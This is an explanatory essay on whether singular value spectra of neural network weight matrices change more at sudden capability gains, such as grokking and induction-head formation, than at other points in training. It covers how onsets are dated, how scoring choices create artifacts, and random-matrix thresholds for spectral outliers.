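# Do weight-matrix spectra change more at sudden capability gains than at other times in training?

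## The question, and the background it needs

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Most of its abilities improve gradually, but some are missing for much of training and then appear within a small fraction of it. The weights are arranged in matrices, and each matrix has a spectrum, a list of numbers called singular values that measure how strongly the matrix scales its input in different directions. Researchers have repeatedly found that these spectra change around the time an ability appears, but that doesn't establish whether they change more then than at other times in the same training run.

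Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, encountered the problem in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. The network saw the answers for 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs and memorized them within 250 training steps. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low for thousands of steps, then climbed to 95%, at step 6,500 in the fastest run and step 21,000 in the slowest. The spectra also changed. The effective rank of one weight matrix, roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts with appreciable strength, fell by about 60%.

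Some of that 60% fall would probably have happened without the new ability, because the effective rank also fell by 15–23% in seven runs that memorized their training problems and never got any further. How much is hard to say from these runs, since six of the seven used a weaker weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights toward zero at every step. In another network in the same work, a late fall in effective rank ranged from 0.5% to 14.9% depending on the choice of weight decay alone. The work is a preprint from October 2026, with no peer review on record.

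### Training runs and singular values

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is higher when the network's answers are worse) and shifts every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A run may take tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. For language models, researchers often measure progress through training by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed so far instead of steps.

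A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Anyone studying a finished run has only its checkpoints, so the spacing between them limits how precisely a change can be dated. Mehendale and Chopra saved one every 250 steps. Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, has 154 per run: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A gain that takes 300 steps in the middle of a Pythia run can fall entirely between two checkpoints, which then show only the weights before and after it.

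A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of one experiment, but they rarely come out the same. All the successful runs in the addition experiment had the same task, architecture and settings, yet the steps at which their gains came differed by a factor of three.

The spectrum comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

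W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along the direction v, multiplies that by the strength σ, and sends the result out along the direction u. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The strengths, called singular values, are never negative and by convention are listed from largest to smallest. A matrix that takes in 128 numbers and puts out 512, like the one whose effective rank fell in the addition network, has 128 singular values.

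A network's weights can change substantially without changing their spectra, because singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its input, but not which directions it stretches or where it sends them. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second alone has singular values 3 and 1. A matrix that does the same and then swaps the coordinates computes something different but has the same singular values.

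### Gains during a run and gains between model sizes

The word "emergence" has two meanings, and the better-known one compares different models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, on three-digit addition and subtraction, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the version with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. Each point in the paper's plots is a separate model, so the plots don't show any single network gaining an ability during training.

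Researchers dispute whether those jumps are real. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that an all-or-nothing measure such as exact-match accuracy can create the jump, while the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly with size. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in six of their own tasks, where the loss was already improving in models too small to beat chance, but they did not think this explained why accuracy then rose sharply. The same concern applies within a single training run, where the choice of measure can affect when a gain appears to happen and whether it looks sudden.

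The two kinds of emergence seem to be connected through the random seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and looked for the checkpoint at which each run first solved a sequence-repetition task. Runs learned the task abruptly and at scattered points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. At the two largest sizes all ten runs learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a matching pattern in finished models. Runs of a given size split into a group that does well and a group that does badly, so a plot with one run per size can show a jump or a smooth line depending on the seeds. A jump between sizes may therefore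 partly reflect which runs had jumped before training ended, though this is an inference from two recent studies of small models.

A single training run is the right setting for studying spectra because one can follow the same matrix from checkpoint to checkpoint. A small model and a large one have matrices of different shapes, so their spectra would differ even if the two models had identical abilities.

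### Grokking and induction heads

Two sudden gains have become the standard test cases. One is grokking, which is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Every number was presented as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, and the network had to infer the structure from the filled-in cells. When half the table was used for training, accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

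That example is extreme. The experimenters had switched off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin, and the gap shrinks with more training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks, so the delay depends a good deal on the training setup. Grokking is convenient for studying spectra because the runs fit on a single graphics processor, which makes it practical to repeat them with many seeds. Thousands of steps can also separate memorizing from generalizing, so spectral changes that accompany one can be distinguished from those that accompany the other.

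The formation of induction heads is the standard example of a sudden capability gain in language models. An attention head is a component that lets the network use information from earlier tokens as it processes each token. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has already mentioned "the Dursleys" and the network has just read "Durs" again, the induction head raises the probability of "leys". This requires two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it, and the induction head then searches those records for a match to the current token.

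Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) and then stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-layer circuit that induction heads normally require, had no bump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models made the gain too, which is good evidence that the heads cause the gain in small models. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the gain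 appear together, and the researchers consider this evidence weaker because they had only about 15 checkpoints per large model.

Later work on small models suggests that a sudden drop in loss can come from gradual changes inside the network, which matters for spectra. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a matching task and held chosen parts of the internal activity fixed throughout training to see what each part contributed. The loss stayed on a plateau while the network picked between two candidate labels at random, then dropped almost to zero. They found three subcircuits that each developed smoothly and whose interaction could account for the seemingly discontinuous drop. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small model to 19 quantities and finds that three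 of them, which together make up the induction head, drive the fall in loss.

If that is how sudden gains generally work, the weights may not change in any unusual way when behavior changes. The parts develop at their ordinary pace, and the ability appears when the last one is good enough. We therefore have to measure whether the spectra jump at the onset (the step at which the ability counts as having appeared), because a jump in accuracy doesn't show that they do.

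### Why look at weights at all

Accuracy on a test is a more direct sign of an ability than any property of a matrix, but someone has to think of writing the test. Olsson and colleagues argued that abrupt changes are worth studying partly because, if abilities can form suddenly, so can undesired or dangerous behavior. A spectrum can be computed from the weights alone, so if sudden gains left a reliable signature there, a developer could look for it at every checkpoint and detect a gain that nobody had thought to test for.

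The hope has some basis in work on finished networks. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the spectra of weight matrices with what random matrix theory predicts for pure noise, and sorted networks into "5+1 Phases of Training" by how far their spectra departed from that prediction. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied similar measures to hundreds of published models without access to training or test data. Measures based on the shape of the spectrum's upper tail correlated well with reported accuracy within families of related models. They also distinguished well-trained models from poorly trained ones, which measures of overall size often could not. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used 120,000 small image networks and reports predictors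 that rank networks by accuracy from simple weight statistics, with an R² above 0.98.

These results do not yet provide a way to monitor training. A measure could rank models well against each other and still show no change when one of them suddenly gains a capability. The predictors in the image-network study also learned from networks whose accuracy was already known, and an alarm for unknown abilities would have no such data to learn from. Even a working alarm would show only that something had changed, and people would still have to find out what.

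### Spectra never hold still

The larger obstacle is that spectra change throughout training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*The Stability of Singular Distribution*, ICML 2026) tracked the singular values of GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, after rescaling each spectrum to sum to one. In the smallest model, the change from one step to the next peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, then settled at around 0.0001. The weights were still far from their final values at that point and kept changing. So the spectrum can change a hundred times as much per step early in training as it does later, whatever the network is learning.

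This problem especially affects induction heads because they form early, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training a large model. A big spectral change in that window might come from the heads forming or from the broader changes at the start of training. In the same early period, the loss of Zhang and colleagues' smallest model fell from about 10 to about 4, so the network was learning many things at once.

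The rule of thumb that spectra change fastest early in training depends on what one measures. Rescaling removes changes in a matrix's overall size, which follow a different timeline. *Diffract* (2026), a study of language models with up to 13 billion parameters, reports that the weight matrices start out with the spectrum of a random matrix and that their norms, which measure overall size, peak only at around 100 billion tokens. Induction heads form long before that. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the large singular values of a transformer's matrix also grow faster than the small ones, a trend not tied to any one ability.

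Spectra can change even when there is almost nothing to learn. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so each weight update contains some noise. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) works out the effect of this noise alone, assuming the systematic part of the update is negligible. The singular values behave like particles that move randomly and repel their neighbors, and the spectrum spreads out. A wider spectrum late in training is therefore poor evidence of a new skill unless one knows how much spreading to expect from noise alone.

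A change in the spectrum when an ability appears therefore proves little until we compare it with the change over the same number of steps, at the same stage of training, when no ability appeared. Runs that differ only in their random seed provide some of these comparisons. At step 6,500, one of Mehendale and Chopra's networks was just reaching 95% accuracy on unseen problems, while another needed another 14,500 steps to get there.

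## Deciding that a gain was sudden, and dating it

To compare the spectral change at a gain with the change at other times, we need to know the training step at which the gain happened. A researcher dates the gain by choosing a test, a way to score it, the score that counts as having the ability and how long that score must hold, then finding the first saved checkpoint that meets these criteria. Each choice can move the date by thousands of steps. If the date is wrong, the window meant to contain the gain may miss it.

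### The choices behind a date

Billa (2026) states all of these choices in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, a single-author preprint, which makes it a useful example. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, each at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included copying, comparing numbers, addition and multiplication. Billa dates a network's acquisition of a task to the first step where its accuracy on that task reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row.

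A 50% accuracy threshold is informative only if guessing scores well below it. In the parity task, the network classifies a string of bits as having an odd or even number of ones, so guessing is right half the time. In the comparison task, the answer is "less", "equal" or "greater". Two random two-digit numbers are rarely equal, so a network that always answers "less" scores about 49.4%, and chance variation can push it past 50%. This seems to have happened with Billa's smallest network, which acquired two-digit comparison at step 400 but one-digit comparison, which should be easier, only at step 1,100. One-digit numbers are equal more often, so always answering "less" scores only 45% there. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't affect the harder arithmetic tasks on which Billa's main claims rest, because guessing scores far lower on those.

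The holding period protects against lucky scores, but Billa counts it in checkpoints, which get further apart as training goes on. There is one every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. A score that has to hold for three checkpoints in a row therefore has to last 200 steps early in training but 4,000 steps near the end. A holding period measured in steps would keep the requirement the same throughout.

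The wide spacing late in training also makes the date less precise. One of Billa's networks is recorded as acquiring two-digit multiplication at step 54,000, which only means that it crossed the threshold for good between steps 52,000 and 54,000, and no onset rule can narrow that interval.

### Three rules on one series

Suppose a network has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and its accuracy on some test goes like this (the numbers are invented):

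| Step (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 37 | 45 | 51 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 57 | 58 |

Three reasonable rules give three different onsets. The last column of the next table shows the effect of a hypothetical scoring fault that gives the checkpoint at step 14,000 a score of 80% instead of 57%.

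| Rule | Onset | Onset with the faulty reading |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% for three checkpoints in a row | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| At least 80% of the run's own highest accuracy | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Steepest rise between two checkpoints | 4,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 |

The absolute threshold gives a date well after the jump, because the jump stops short of 50% and accuracy then rises slowly past it. It is also the only one of the three rules that can return no date. A study of spectra needs runs that never learn the task for comparison, but the other two rules will assign an "onset" even to a run whose accuracy fluctuates between 1% and 4%, since every run has a highest accuracy and a steepest rise.

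Setting the threshold at a fraction of the maximum is useful when runs level off at different heights, but a single late reading can then change the date of an earlier gain. The faulty 80% reading raises the threshold from 46.4% to 64%, which no other checkpoint reaches, and moves the onset by 7,000 steps. If three checkpoints in a row had to reach the threshold, the run would have no onset. A lower fraction is less sensitive to such errors. At half the maximum, the fault moves the onset only from step 5,000 to step 6,000. Replacing the maximum with an average of the last few checkpoints also helps.

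The steepest rise comes closest to what most people mean by a sudden gain. It still gives the right date despite this fault, but only because the false jump of 22 points is smaller than the real one of 29. A false reading above 87% would have made this rule give the wrong date too. For spectra, a sensible compromise is to use an absolute threshold to decide whether a run made the gain and the steepest rise to decide when, with both rules written down before looking at the weights.

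### Whether the score creates the jump

The choice between accuracy and a smoother score is behind the main dispute about sudden gains. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from simple arithmetic. Suppose a network gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability

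accuracy ≈ pᴸ

As p, the chance of getting each token right, rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Accuracy stays low and then climbs sharply, even though p rises steadily. It reaches 50% only when p is about 0.87, whereas accuracy on a one-token answer reaches 50% when p is 0.5. Two tests of the same skill can therefore have different onsets just because one requires longer answers.

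Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, exact accuracy jumped with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. A small test can also miss low accuracy. A model that gets one sum in 500 right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, and on larger tests even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the abilities that earlier annotators had labeled emergent appeared under only two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is either 0 or 1. All of these comparisons are between models of different sizes.

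Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and they did follow individual runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. On the exam questions, the probability the model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score, also stayed flat until about that point. A third score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved earlier, but they argue that this error can fall without the model getting better at the task.

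This is good evidence that a gain can have a real starting point, not one produced by the scoring, but weak evidence that the gain is sudden, because performance climbed gradually after the turning point as the loss fell. The checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart. Induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models formed within about 2.5 billion tokens, and a gain that fast would have fallen between two checkpoints.

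The ReFORM Reading Group raises a different objection in slides also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026). It argues that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities, and that some benchmarks matter in their own right. This seems right about behavior. Someone who needs a five-digit sum needs all five digits, so a network that goes from 3% to 59% accuracy has become useful, however p changed. But if p rose steadily throughout the jump in accuracy, there is no particular reason to expect the weight spectra to change faster during it.

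### What an accuracy date and a log-probability date mark

Billa dated every gain by both accuracy and log-probability. Log-probability here is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to each correct token, averaged over tokens. It rises toward zero as the network gives the correct tokens higher probability. Billa's log-probability date is the first step at which this average passes the midpoint between its initial and final values and stays past it for three checkpoints. This date came 3 to 15 times earlier than the accuracy date. Accuracy at that step was typically between 0 and 15%.

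A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. Billa's networks choose among 41 characters, so a network that spreads its probability evenly gives the correct character a 2.4% chance, which is a natural log-probability of about −3.7. If the network ends up giving the correct character a probability near 1, the final log-probability is close to zero and the midpoint is about −1.86, or a probability of 16%. At that midpoint, if errors are independent, the network would get a three-character answer right 0.4% of the time. Much of the rise to the midpoint doesn't require arithmetic. If a network learns only that answers to sums are made of digits, the correct character's probability rises from 1 in 41 to 1 in 10, which is 38% of the total rise in log-probability.

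So the log-probability midpoint marks when the network has ruled out most of the wrong characters, and the accuracy threshold marks when it gets whole answers right more than half the time. Billa prefers accuracy because its meaning is clear, which is reasonable for describing what a network can do. For a study of weights, the log-probability date also has an advantage, because the training loss is the negative average log-probability and accuracy plays no part in the updates. A spectral change that accompanied the learning could be over long before the accuracy date, so it makes sense to measure the spectra around both dates.

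The choice of how to date a gain can reverse a conclusion about what came first. Billa's main claim is that a change in the network's internal activity precedes the ability on hard tasks. This holds for every accuracy threshold from 30% to 70% and for holding periods of 3, 5 and 10 checkpoints. But if the gain is dated by the log-probability midpoint, the internal change came first in only 22% of the hard cases in the 85-million-parameter network. If it is dated a quarter of the way up the log-probability scale, the internal change came first in no hard cases at any of the five network sizes Billa compared. Billa correctly answers that the network can't yet do the task at those points, but "before the gain" here means before accuracy rose, and the log-probability had already been rising for some time.

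### The axis can make a gain look sudden

Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis, as researchers often do, can make a steady gain look sudden. Every factor of ten takes up the same width on such an axis. Suppose a network's accuracy rises in a straight line from zero at the start of training to 100% at step 100,000. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 100,000, the first four-fifths of its width shows accuracy rising only to 10%, which the network reaches at step 10,000. The second half of the gain, from step 50,000 onward, falls in the last 6% of the axis. The ReFORM slides make the same point about model size with the formula y = exp(−A·e^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of the number of parameters. With A = 10,000 and α = 10, an accuracy curve that comes from a smooth scaling law looks almost like a step.

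The axis has the opposite effect on early gains and can make a fast one look slow. A gain that lasts from step 100 to step 1,000 takes up less than 1% of that training run but a fifth of the axis.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear scale of training time. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five seeds, and sampled 30,000 tokens from each checkpoint over 600 epochs. They called a generated word correct if it occurs in the training text. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. They also counted correct words in stretches of 21 words and compared the counts with those expected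 if correct words occurred at random. Two measures of the difference had a kink at epochs 230–250, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

A linear axis removes one possible illusion, but the evidence for a sudden transition is still thin. The proposed window is 20 epochs wide. However, the vocabulary of correct words accelerates from epoch 250 to 400, which is closer to a quarter of the run, and the paper places its epoch 350 snapshot in the "transition band". Hong and Hong argue that several measures agree, but all of them come from the same generated text and most depend on the same division into correct and incorrect words, so their agreement is less surprising than it sounds. By default, the model also generated that text by always choosing the most likely character. A small shift in probability can change which character that is, so the measures may contain the kind of threshold that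 Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. The methods describe no smooth curve to compare the kinks with.

Some researchers plot abilities against the loss instead of the training step. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models gained abilities after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but models of all sizes gained a given ability at about the same pretraining loss. That makes loss a good axis for comparing models of different sizes. Within one run, though, a change spread over thousands of steps can look instantaneous on this axis if the loss is flat during those steps.

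### What averages conceal

Researchers usually average over seeds to get cleaner curves, but when only some seeds learn a task, the average can match none of the individual networks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the clearest example. The researchers trained networks from 200 seeds at each model size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Some runs succeeded and others failed. As models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly, while the average over all seeds rose much more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually.

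The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the largest loss on any single token, which changes continuously, so the split isn't a product of all-or-nothing scoring. They also made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the final layers of each, and retrained them on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. The losses on those questions again fell into more than one group, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Schaeffer's arithmetic can't explain these results. However, the researchers compared finished models and dated nothing within a run, so the results don't show that any of these networks learned quickly.

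Averaging causes a related problem for dates. The gains in Mehendale and Chopra's addition networks came up to 14,500 steps apart. Even if each network had made its whole gain within a few hundred steps, their average accuracy would have risen gradually over that whole period. Averaging a spectral measure in the same way would spread out its changes just as much, and could hide a real burst at the onset. The remedy is to date each run separately and align the runs at their onsets before averaging, keeping runs that never made the gain separate.

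Averaging over test examples can make gradual gains look sudden or hide sudden ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that pooling easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold even when each group improves more smoothly on its own. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses the opposite problem. If a network learns many skills abruptly but at different times, the steps add up to a smooth curve, and each step becomes harder to see as the number of skills grows.

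To find such steps, they track the loss on each example separately and split each change in it among the directions in which the weights moved. The share for each direction is roughly the slope of the loss along it multiplied by how far the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. They then group examples whose losses along a direction fall at similar times. They tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, measuring every 20 steps. Grouping by ordinary loss separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry. Grouping by loss along a direction raised that to 97%.

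Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning one that starts after step 1,000, when the overall loss has leveled off. The share was 0% with ordinary loss and 35.5% with the divided loss. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve speeds up the most, but even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% therefore shows that much of the learning is timed differently from what the overall loss suggests, but not that each gain was abrupt. The experiments used small models, and the researchers note that the method depends on frequent checkpoints, which may be too expensive for large models.

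A stretch of training with no gain on the tests used may still contain gains on other tests. If such hidden gains are common, spectra may change during these stretches for the same reason they change at the known onset, which would make a real effect harder to see.

### A test of suddenness

BIG-Bench's emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* calls breakthroughness, already measures suddenness. It divides the total gain by the typical change between neighboring points, taken as the square root of the median squared change. The invented series above scores about 35, and a straight line with the same total gain and number of points would score 14. But the score was designed for comparing model sizes, and it is unreliable on training runs. Every extra checkpoint on the final plateau adds another tiny change and lowers the median, so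 a researcher could make any gain look more sudden by training for longer after it.

A better measure for a single run is the share of the total gain that falls within a short window:

share = largest gain in any window of fixed length ÷ total gain over the run

It is safer to calculate the total gain by subtracting the average of the first few checkpoints from the average of the last few than by using the extremes. In the invented series, averaging three checkpoints at each end gives a total gain of 54.7 points. The largest gain in any 1,000-step window is 29 points, which is 53% of the total in 7% of the run.

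That share needs a baseline, because even a gradual gain is faster in the middle than at the ends. One can fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the same run and compute its largest share in the same way. The curve's steepness must be limited, or the curve will reproduce the jump. Suppose the researcher decides beforehand that a gain is gradual if its middle 80% takes at least a quarter of the run, here 3,500 steps. A logistic curve of that width makes at most 30% of its gain in any 1,000-step window, well below 53%. The cutoff is a convention, so a careful study would report results for more than one.

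The window with the largest share of the gain will also tend to be one whose share was inflated by chance. To check for this, the researcher can add the test's sampling error to the fitted curve many times and count how often the largest share reaches the observed one. With 1,000 fresh questions at each checkpoint, the error in a single window's share is around 4 percentage points, so 53% stands out clearly. With 50 questions, the error is around 17 points, and a gradual gain could produce 53% by chance.

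The test should use a linear step axis and one run at a time, and it is worth doing separately with accuracy and with log-probability. A run that passes on both made a sudden gain by any ordinary standard. If a run passes only on accuracy, the jump may come from the scoring, so the run should go in a separate group when the spectra are compared.

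## When learning shows in the singular values, and when it does not

A gain can pass these tests and have a reliable date without a detectable change in the singular values. There is still good reason to look for one, because of how training changes a matrix. For each example, the training program calculates a correction by multiplying two lists of numbers, the activity that entered the matrix and the error signal for its outputs. The correction therefore has the same form as one piece σuvᵀ of the singular value decomposition. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) builds a theory of training on this fact, writing a trained matrix as its random starting values plus a sum of such pieces.

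If a new skill repeatedly needs the same response to the same kind of input, the corrections to the weights point in similar directions. They add up to a single pattern that strengthens during training, and once it is strong enough, it must produce a large singular value.

### How strong a pattern must be

The simplest model of a matrix that has picked up one skill is

W = X + s·uvᵀ

where X is random and the second term is the skill, which turns an input along v into an output along u with strength s. Suppose the matrix is 1,024 by 1,024 and the entries of X have a standard deviation of 0.02. X then typically sends an input of length 1 to an output of length 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64. It stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values fill the range from 0 to 1.28, twice the typical length. These values are the bulk, and 1.28 is its edge.

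Weak patterns don't raise the largest singular value, even a little. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for a closely related problem about random data in which one direction varies more than the rest. With as many samples as variables, that direction produces an outlier eigenvalue only if its variance is more than twice that of the others. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same critical value for real data. They wrote that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for this value.

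Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended the result to singular values and to many kinds of noise. Their equation makes the threshold easier to understand. For a square matrix, an outlier can exist at a value z above the edge only if

average of z/(z² − t²) over the singular values t of X = 1/s

The left side measures how strongly the random part responds at z. The response is greatest at the edge, close to the random singular values, and falls toward zero farther out. For a strong pattern, 1/s is small, so the falling curve passes through it somewhere above the edge, and the outlier lies at that point. For a weak pattern, 1/s is higher than the curve ever gets, so there is no outlier. The curve has a finite maximum because the random singular values thin out toward the edge. In this example the maximum is 1/0.64, so the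 threshold is 0.64. Solving the equation for z gives

largest singular value ≈ s + 0.64²/s if s is above 0.64, and 1.28 otherwise

| Strength of the pattern, s | Largest singular value | Squared overlap of its direction with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.285 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 1.50 | 1.77 | 0.82 |

A pattern of strength 1.0 produces an outlier at about 1.41, but one of strength 0.5 produces none. The weaker pattern doesn't show up in the rest of the spectrum either, because adding one pattern can move each singular value no farther than its neighbors, which here are about 0.001 apart. For a matrix with n rows and m columns and entries of standard deviation σ, the edge is σ(√n + √m) and the threshold for an outlier is σ(nm)^¼.

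A pattern that leaves no outlier among the singular values can still matter to the network. Suppose a later layer responds only to output along u. For an input along v, the pattern contributes 0.5 along u, while the random part contributes only about 0.02 because its output is spread over all 1,024 directions. The later layer therefore gets a signal about 25 times stronger than the noise.

Now suppose the pattern strengthens steadily, by 0.01 every 100 steps. The matrix has no outlier until step 6,400 and has one after that, so the outlier appears abruptly even though the pattern grows smoothly. But the largest singular value doesn't jump. At a strength of 0.70, it is only 0.005 above the edge. By the scaling that Baik and colleagues give, the largest singular value of a purely random matrix of this size varies by about that much from one draw to the next. The outlier grows faster as the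 pattern strengthens, at 16% of the pattern's own rate at strength 0.70 and 59% at strength 1.00. A change score would therefore grow gradually after the threshold and wouldn't peak there.

### Outliers that form during training

Several 2026 preprints work out when such outliers appear in teacher-student models. In these models, a fixed "teacher" generates the correct answers, and a "student" that starts out random learns to reproduce them. Because the theorist knows the teacher, they also know which pattern the student should learn.

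The most transparent case is in Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*. The teacher is a single pattern of strength 1, the student is one linear layer, and the inputs are uncorrelated with unlimited data. Each training step with step size ε then replaces the student by a weighted average of itself and the teacher:

new W = (1 − ε)W + ε·teacher

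The random part shrinks by the same proportion at every step while the pattern grows toward 1. For a square matrix whose random part starts at the scale above, 0.64, the pattern overtakes it at step

t = −ln(1 + 0.64) / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, that is around step 49. The pattern's strength is only 0.39 by then, but the random part has shrunk to 0.39, and the threshold has shrunk with it.

The update rule in this model makes the loss fall by about 2% of its current value at every step, including those around step 49. A real spectral transition therefore occurs while learning is steady. Park and colleagues also find that with very large steps, an outlier can appear after a single update and then lose its alignment with the teacher as training continues.

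Outliers can also vanish. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, again use a linear student and a one-pattern teacher, but they add noise to the answers and let the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The student learns the high-variance directions faster than the rest, by a factor of 100 in their main example. The outcome depends mostly on the strength of the teacher's pattern. A weak pattern never produces an outlier, and a strong one produces an outlier that stays. At intermediate strengths, an outlier emerges and the bulk later reabsorbs it. If all directions have the same variance, an outlier never disappears once it has formed. Simulations with 500-by-500 matrices matched the predicted spectra, and the same three outcomes appeared with a continuous range of input variances.

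In Coeurdoux and colleagues' solution, the student's copy of the teacher's pattern keeps growing throughout training, so the outlier's disappearance doesn't mean the student has forgotten the pattern. The outlier disappears because the student also fits the noise in the answers along the slow directions, which widens the bulk until it covers the pattern. They interpret this phase as overfitting but leave an exact account of the test error to later work. They track the eigenvalues of the student matrix added to its transpose because the student matrix's singular values would be much harder to solve for.

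### How far the models are from a transformer

These models have one layer, one pattern to learn and no attention. Park and colleagues extend their model to nonlinear networks, but their formulas for these networks cover only the first update, and they rely on simulations after that. The threshold theorem also assumes that the pattern is independent of the noise. Training violates this assumption because the error signals that build the pattern have passed through the random starting weights.

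Lauditi and colleagues derive a condition for outliers that accounts for this dependence in very wide nonlinear networks. Its predictions matched small networks with three hidden layers. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, showed the same general pattern, with a few outliers separating from an otherwise stable bulk over thousands of steps. Networks 256 channels wide behaved much like those 2,048 channels wide.

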